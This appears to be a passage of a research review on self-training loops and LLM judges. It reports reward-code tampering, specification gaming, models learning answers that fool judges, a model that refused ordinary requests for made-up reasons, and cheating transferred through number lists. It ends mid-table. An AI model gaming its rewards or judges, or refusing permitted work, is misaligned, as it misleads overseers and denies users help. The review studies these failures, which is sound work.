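Agents can also learn to tamper with their reward when solving the task would earn them more. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes earlier experiments with small agents that navigate grid worlds. The agents received reward for satisfying artificial needs, such as exploring or picking up objects, and could also press an easy reset that satisfied the needs at once. Solving the task was still the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the paper on those experiments, reports that agents solved a locked-door task in only 2 of 80 runs when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The reset gives reward immediately, which may be why agents learned to use it before they learned the longer sequence of actions that solved the task.

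Metoyer then searched for rewards that helped agents learn in worlds without a reset. With the chosen reward, agents averaged an 83% success rate over training on one task. When Metoyer retrained agents with the same reward and a free reset, the rate fell to 14%. Testing a reward where tampering is impossible is therefore a poor way to predict how it will perform where tampering is possible.

Language models have also tampered with reward code without being directly trained to do so. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and co-authors trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a task they had not trained on. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) that this happened in less than 1% of trials. Retraining the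 models to stop gaming the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behavior, and neither did training them to be harmless.

The low rate is consistent with Africa and Ting's near-perfect grades. Their algorithm rewarded the model each time it wrote a higher grade, whereas Denison and co-authors tested whether gaming would generalise to an act that training had never rewarded. If a self-training loop rewarded those rare edits, it could make them more common.

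Uuk and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence for reward hacking, not the risk itself, as "weakly plausible". One reason is that the series of tasks was artificial, and ordinary training might not produce the same progression. Later, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that ordinary reasoning training did increase gaming in general, raising its rate by 32% to 170%. Common safeguards applied when the models were used did not fully eliminate it.

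## Training against one's own judge: convincing wrong answers

In Africa and Ting's experiment, a model could raise its reward by writing a higher grade. If training acts only on the answers, the model can raise its reward only by writing answers that its judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how many of the accepted answers are right.

### The loop and its hidden answer key

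Zhou trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference solution. Answers graded 0.5 or higher counted as accepted. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, but unlike SPIN, it uses no reference answers.

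As an audit, a program compared the final answers with the known ones, and neither the model nor the judge was given the results. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6% of its answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Its true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones. They were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but used the known answers to choose the pairs. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

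### Where the gap comes from

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate) and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false-positive rate). Then

$$\text{acceptance} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f,$$

$$\text{gap} = \text{acceptance} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t).$$

The gap is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $t$ was 0.964. The formula gives an acceptance rate of $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.716$, which matches the measured rate, so the gap was already 0.507. Training widened it to 0.735, so about two-thirds of the final gap came from faults the judge had at the start.

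Since $f$ cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed $1-a$. This bound holds for any judge, so it is not evidence for a particular cause, but it does show where a bad judge can do the most damage.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
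| 4B model, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the first two rows by switching off the models' thinking mode and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. This left many errors for the judge to accept. The headline result therefore comes from a model performing far below its ability. When the same model could reason at length, the gap was small, and on TruthfulQA the judge slightly understated the model's accuracy.

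Accuracy can also be low on hard tasks without any such restriction. With full reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and its own verdicts overstated this accuracy by 27.5 points. Zhou measured this gap before training, so the result does not show how much training would have widened it.

A strict judge also limits inflation. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy then grew less than Qwen's did.

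### Regrading with the starting judge

Zhou also had the untrained 4B model grade wrong answers to 128 of the test questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the answers from before training and 89% of those from after. For the 8B model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%.

This is close to the fourth test, which checks whether a score rose because the answers changed or because the judge did. Accuracy on the subset was about 30%. If the frozen 4B judge still accepted 96% of correct answers, it would have accepted about 91% of all the new answers. Zhou reports the same rate for the loop on this subset, so the change in the answers is enough to explain the rise.

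The starting judge probably produced every label behind the headline result, because the first audit matches the untrained model and the second appears to follow one round of updates. In a longer experiment with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

### Other judges accept the same errors

If the failure occurred only when a model judges its own answers, a judge from another model family should reject the new errors. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to four other models, without training any of them.

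| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 11.4 points |

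These figures come from the run with the weakest effect. Across three runs, the panel of three families accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Self-preference cannot explain why Gemma accepts 92% of another model's wrong answers. The result looks much more like the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues found with frozen reward models. Training optimized for answers that one imperfect judge would accept, and many of those answers exploited weaknesses that other judges also had. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that models and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other, but here Llama and Gemma shared the blind spots without adapting.

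The effect transfers only partly to Llama, whose rise is about a third of the self-judge's, so training also exploited weaknesses particular to Qwen3-4B or its family. But a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B would have the same weaknesses, so even this part of the self-judge's rise does not require a judge that changes during training.

### Why a panel helps so little

Suppose three judges each accept 90% of wrong answers that look convincing and 10% of those that look clumsy. If half the wrong answers look convincing, each judge accepts 50% of them. All three accept a wrong answer $0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3$, or about 36%, of the time, because they tend to accept the same convincing ones. If their errors were independent, the figure would be only 12.5%. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers convincing, the same three judges all accept about 66% of them.

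Zhou proves a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, so is any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. In the experiment, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges had erred independently. In 255 cases, training replaced an answer that the panel had not unanimously accepted with one that it did. In 117 of those cases, no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

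Earlier work had found the same dependence between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more if the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, the ten are equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, so asking one judge repeatedly has a similar problem.

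Zhou then used the panel as the reward, training a model to satisfy all three judges. The model's accuracy did not change, but the panel accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### The Gemma runs

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, auditing 256 questions in each of five runs. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance ended at 60% and 64%, and neither change was statistically significant. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so training against a judge with exploitable faults can inflate acceptance but doesn't always do so.

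Qwen3-4B regraded the wrong answers from three of these runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two runs with inflation, and ended at 31% in the one without. Gemma's answers also grew longer in the inflated runs, but Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so length alone does not explain why the judges accepted wrong answers.

### Training against frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that this failure can happen even when the judge stays fixed. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with a separate frozen model judging each solution without a reference answer. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps.

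| Frozen judge | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Across twelve combinations of model and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 points on average, while acceptance rose in all eleven where Wang recorded it. Training the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model on known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably limited its gains. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with known answers.

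The 7B judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Better judges generally accepted fewer new errors, but size did not guarantee quality across model families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely.

Wang found weaker transfer than Zhou. Errors that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge gave little or no extra advantage with a Llama judge, while errors that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly worked on Llama. A weak judge may have more faults that other judges don't share, which training can exploit without producing errors that would convince a better judge.

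Frozen judges can also teach a model to withhold correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. On questions outside the training set, the trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

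The model became more extreme than its judge. Under the strict settings, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. A trained model's errors can therefore exceed its judge's even when the judge stays fixed.

By contrast, models mostly memorised the wrong answers that a judge had rewarded for the question concerned, but they carried the rewarded form of an answer, such as its length, to new questions. This suggests that Zhou's models learned a convincing way of presenting errors more than a set of false facts.

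### Selection and revision without training

A judge can also inflate scores without any weight updates. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then select the ones it judged best. With one program per problem, the model's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge with 8 billion parameters still had a gap of 38 points.

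Bayes' rule explains much of this. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attempts that are correct, $\epsilon$ the judge's false-positive rate and $\rho$ the share of attempts it accepts. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If half the attempts are correct, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 1% are correct, about 91% are wrong. The paper's checks by human experts confirmed that false positives become more common when a model needs more attempts to get one past the judge.

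Revision adds a complication, because the judge's prompt can change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge scored each draft and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated, and the human scores rose in later drafts.

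A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones, while the copy that had also seen earlier drafts and feedback gave the inflated scores. The gap was clearest when the author and judge saw the same history, and was not statistically significant when they saw different amounts of it.

This case is closer to embedded failure than Zhou's. The loop changed the judge through its prompt instead of its weights, and a judge without that history largely avoided the fault. The test was small, though, and used models that are now old.

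### Making the judge commit first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if unsure. On the 128-question subset, the trained model's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the candidate answer.

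When a judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on the questions that the other answer got wrong:

$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's accuracy on those questions}.$$

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. A rate of 71.9% means the judge was not solving them independently, although it was instructed to. Zhou concludes that the answer it was shown influenced its reasoning, much as wrong answers misled GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

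Completely hiding the candidate answer from the judge worked equally well. On the full test set, this blind judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used its verdicts for training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflation, but the trained model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The false-positive rate also stayed near 0.5% in three runs that trained Gemma with Qwen3-4B as the blind judge. One of the matching runs with the ordinary judge had shown no inflation either, so only two of the three comparisons are evidence that the remedy prevented it. The blind judge could also write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so part of its advantage may come from being able to reason at greater length.

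A more basic limitation is the gap between the judge, which solved 93% of the problems, and the same model with its reasoning suppressed, which solved only about 20%. In most real loops, the model would already be reasoning as well as it could, and its judge would often get the same questions wrong. If the judge could solve only 20% of the questions the model got wrong, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 80%. Zhou accepts that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

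### Weak judges

In the programming experiment, committing to a solution first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but raised the 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64. When a judge cannot solve the task, its wrong solution is a poor standard for comparison. A 14B judge did no better than the 8B one.

A critic can help a weak judge in a different way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen, weaker judge. The judge's scores rose as the model's accuracy fell, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained passages written as if by the judge or a critic. In a second setup, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the answer.

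Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used known answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, which helps a developer who has no answer key for deciding when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, letting the model reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the standard judge.

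The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, and it sometimes invented quotations when paired with the weakened judge. Early trials with frozen critics did no better than trials with no critic, so in this experiment the critic had to keep learning as the answers changed.

### Tasks without a final answer

Committing to an answer first also requires answers that a program can compare. A judge that writes its own essay has no simple rule for grading another, because two good essays will not match word for word. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to written criteria or executable tests instead, but leaves this to future work. Kenton and colleagues likewise tested only mathematics, and expect that on subjective tasks it will be harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning.

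In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring could serve as a substitute. They used general requests, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplying the gold-standard scores. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, then froze these models and used them as judges for training other models.

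When judges scored answers immediately, their scores approached the maximum while the gold scores fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although the decline came later with larger judges. With 4B and 8B judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising too, and the resulting Llama-3.1-8B model appeared excellent. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama model's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

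The researchers inspected more than 100 of the Llama model's answers. In all of them, the model refused an ordinary request for made-up reasons and added text praising the refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this pattern, but the judge still accepted it.

The reasoning judges had learned from the reasoning of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, as well as its scores. Models trained against judges that hadn't learned from that reasoning fooled only the judge used in training. One explanation is that the reasoning judges had inherited the gold judge's blind spots, so an answer that fooled one also fooled the other. The gold judge was therefore not an external check, even though it was larger, separate and frozen.

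## Biases passed from one version to the next

A self-training loop can change a model's tendencies without making it less accurate. Suppose a model writes equally good formal and informal answers, and its judge picks the formal ones slightly more often. Training on the judge's choices would make informal answers rarer, but an accuracy test would not detect the change.

Self-preference is the most obvious bias to suspect in a model that judges its own outputs. Researchers disagree about how strong it is, and training each version on the previous one's judgments can amplify other biases even without self-preference.

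### Measuring self-preference

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of equal quality, because a strong model should often pick its own answers even without bias. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25.

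Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from pairs written entirely by other models, in which they designated one answer as the target:

$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{picks its own}) - P(\text{picks the target}).$$

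LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, a self-preference of 0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2% of the time, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

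Yang and colleagues' baseline does not seem to remove general preferences for length or style, although they describe it as doing so. By definition, each answer in a pair takes a turn as the target, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would get a positive score even if it had no special preference for its own work.

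Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. They looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The measure is the average of

$$s(\text{own inferior answer}) - s(\text{other model's inferior answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over a better one. A judge that is merely confused by a hard question should make both mistakes equally often.

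When the researchers reran four earlier experiments this way, only about half of the findings remained statistically significant. On a set of general requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 37.6%, but the probability for other models' inferior answers was similar, differing by 4.9 points. On a reading test, the same model was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for those of other models.

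Some self-preference remained. On the general requests, it was zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but rose to 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points at 7, 14 and 32 billion. A panel of three other models decided which answers were inferior, so part of the measured self-preference could come from the panel and the larger models judging quality differently.

### Does recognition cause it?

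In 2024, Panickssery and co-authors found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar correlation when judges used written criteria. Self-preference also correlated with answer length, and less closely with perplexity.

These correlations do not show that recognition causes the preference. A model with a distinctive style could easily identify its own text, and might rate that style highly no matter who wrote it.

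In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of authorship more directly in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review earlier verdicts for bias and then judge again, with a prompt that labelled each verdict as either the model's own or another model's. Across seven types of bias, with 500 examples each, the label changed the accuracy of the final verdicts by at most 0.8 points. This is good evidence that the label "own" had little effect, but a judge could still favour unlabelled text that resembles what it would have written.

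The judge also became more accurate when it reviewed its own verdicts. Yin and colleagues tested three models on the seven biases, and accuracy or consistency improved in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. Gemma 4 26B's score on a test of the bias towards longer answers rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

However, the researchers had told each model which bias to look for. When they instead asked Claude to look for any systematic bias, its accuracy on the same test rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when they named the bias. The general request worked better for some other biases, but a developer can't rely on it to find a bias nobody has noticed.

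The timing of the warning matters too. Claude initially made 106 errors when judging answers with fabricated academic citations. It corrected 28 of them when it reviewed its verdicts, and 62 when it was warned before judging. In some reviews, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated but still found no bias in its verdict.

### Where self-preference enters a loop

In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and judges all the candidate responses to a prompt. A bias towards its own work therefore can't affect which one it chooses, unless it prefers the most typical responses, which would reinforce its existing tendencies.

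Self-preference matters more when a loop mixes answers from several models, or when a model helps decide whether its successor is better than an outside rival. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* cites 2025 work by Li and co-authors in which judges also favoured models trained on the judges' own synthetic data. A successor trained on its predecessor's answers is such a model when the predecessor is the judge.

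### Political bias over three rounds

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's biases change when it trains on its own output. "Performative" means that the model's behaviour affects which data it later receives. For example, if a news service works better for right-leaning readers, left-leaning readers may leave, and the model then receives fewer prompts from them.

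The researchers simulated this effect instead of observing real users. They first trained a model on 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning American news articles. In each later round, they had the model continue articles and trained it on what it wrote, steadily reducing the share of left-leaning prompts. A classifier then labelled the model's continuations of 1,000 politically balanced articles. The table shows the share it labelled right-leaning for Llama-3.1-8B.

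| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text, weights carried forward | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Real articles, weights carried forward | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Model's text, restarting from the base model | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Real articles, restarting from the base model | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The runs with real articles had the same changing mix of prompts, so they isolate the mix's effect. When weights were carried forward, the mix accounted for about 4 of the 15.5 points. The model's own text added nearly 12, compared with about 4 when each round restarted from the base model.

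The text also became less coherent, but general knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell from 58.2% to 56.5% in the run with the largest political shift. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in political leaning.

A second task measured whether the models preferred uncreative answers to creative ones. This preference grew too, but the raw scores all stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral. The researchers stretched that range in their plots, which makes the changes look larger.

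One bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, shrank while overall accuracy fell. This is not an improvement if the gap shrank because the model did worse on the easy problems.

Keeping the earlier data in the training set slowed the growth of political bias but did not reverse it. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes an earlier experiment with GPT-2 in which right-leaning bias also grew, even when the researchers controlled model collapse. This supports treating bias amplification and model collapse as separate problems.

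In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best remedy for the news task was to generate several continuations and select for fluent ones that resembled the real article, which served as an outside reference. The remedy also drew more data from the disadvantaged group.

The growth in political bias is ordinary degradation, since no judge selected the data in the main runs and the researchers set the change in prompts themselves.

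### When people agree with the labels

A bias can also spread even when every verdict is reasonable. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a model whose better answers also contained an unwanted feature. A preference label records which answer was better but not why, so training can reinforce both the quality and the feature.

The researchers built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers became a training pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

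When GPT-4.1 compared two similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. People who labelled the answers under the same instructions produced almost the same pattern, with 36.1% and 1.3%.

A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to reward the word "AI", giving the version that contained it a higher score in 76.9% of matched pairs. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. The quality of the answers also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen a successful training run.

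Best-of-$n$ sampling shows how quickly selection can do this. In a version of the experiment without the special phrase, 45.4% of single answers mentioned AI. If those answers always beat the others, the share mentioning AI among best-of-four selections would be $1 - 0.546^4$, or 91%. The measured share was 81.6% with the best of four and 97.2% with the best of 16.

Selection did not make the word "AI" more common when answers with and without it were about equally good. But even a weak link between the word and answer quality raised its frequency from 11.0% to 33.2% under best-of-16 selection.

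The problem remained with an unrelated judge, which is the second of the four tests. Four external reward models all preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, but selecting answers with any of them still made the word more common. The cause was the set of answers the judges chose from, so Hahm and colleagues' result is ordinary degradation despite the word "tampering".

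Repeating the whole cycle with new preference data had reduced the amplification by the fifth cycle. By then, most new pairs had "AI" in both answers, so the reward model no longer learned from the labels to favour the word. But the answers also improved more slowly, because good answers and the unwanted word were closely linked.

The same method amplified sexism, statements about self-preservation and the promotion of particular brands. In each case, the researchers deliberately trained the link into the model, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The self-rewarding models' longer answers may be a milder example, since length can accompany real detail.

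### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from the training data may not stop it from spreading. Cloud and co-authors showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
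3. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on the lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and co-authors explain this by the two models' shared starting weights. A simplified version of the argument supposes that both start with weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

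$$\Delta^\top\big(J^\top J\Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. This guarantee covers only the overall direction, not how much of a particular trait will transfer. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the guarantee no longer holds.

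In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. They used small Pythia models with 160 million parameters and measured the probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal. The controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
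|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Biases can pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is typically far smaller. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen, and found that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction.

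More consequential traits can pass between copies of the same model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which carry more information than the sampled text that most self-training loops use. Sampled text was enough in another test. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests, and its own letter counting improved from 27.3% to 59.8%.

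### Do successive versions share a start?

The answer depends on how the developer trains the next version:

- **Restarting from the same base model.** Version 1 is the base model plus some change, and version 2 starts from that base and trains on version 1's output. This matches the teacher and student in the experiments.
- **Carrying the weights forward.** Version 2 begins as an exact copy of version 1, so $\Delta$ is zero. Training on unselected samples then has no average direction, and version 1's traits persist simply because its weights do. New leanings have to come from selection or chance.
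- **Starting from a new base model.** The models no longer share a start, so subliminal transfer should usually be weak. Traits can still pass through the visible content of the data.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices. They found that transfer weakened or disappeared if those matrices were too small or too large. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and none with Llama 3.1. In one run, a Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt.

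Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect is not limited to LoRA. But it may depend on settings that a developer would not otherwise choose.

Filtering can work if it targets the right tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of the signal came from the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed the effect. Finding these positions requires a comparison model without the trait, which a developer may not have if the trait has been present since the first version.

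### Traits that pass through preference labels

A judge can also transmit a trait without writing any of the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy scored each list by how much more probable it became when the prompt said that the judge loved a certain animal:

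$$\log p(\text{list} \mid \text{loves the animal}) - \log p(\text{list} \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

The highest- and lowest-scoring lists became a DPO pair. To check that the labels carried the preference, the researchers trained another model with every pair reversed. The model trained on the normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the reversed model did on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas.

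They then ran a second round in which the trained models wrote the lists. The gap in preference between the normal and reversed models grew by 42% to 65% with supervised fine-tuning, but shrank by 28% to 87% with DPO. So another round does not always strengthen the trait, although the paper's abstract says traits strengthen across rounds.

The scoring method makes this experiment a poor model of most self-rewarding loops, in which the judge writes a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the same judge to write its choice between two lists, the preference did not transfer in the intended direction. A judge with the preference trained into its weights transferred it more successfully for some animals, but the results were inconsistent.

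### A two-point bias over 50 rounds

A hypothetical example shows how a judging bias could compound. Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, A and B, at first using each half the time. It writes two answers to every prompt, and the judge keeps one. When the two answers differ in style, the judge keeps A 52% of the time instead of 50%. The next version then uses the styles in exactly the same proportions as the kept answers.

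If $p$ is the share of answers in style A and $q$ is the chance that the judge prefers A, the share in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + (2q-1)\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.52$, the first round raises the share of A from 50% to 51%. A frozen judge keeps $q$ at 0.52. If the moving judge's bias grows with the model's own use of A, so that $q = 0.5 + 0.04p$, then $q$ also starts at 0.52 but approaches 0.54 as the share of A approaches 100%.

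The external check replaces 10% of each round's training data with human answers that are always half A and half B.

| Share of style A | Frozen judge | Moving judge | Frozen judge, 10% human answers | Moving judge, 10% human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
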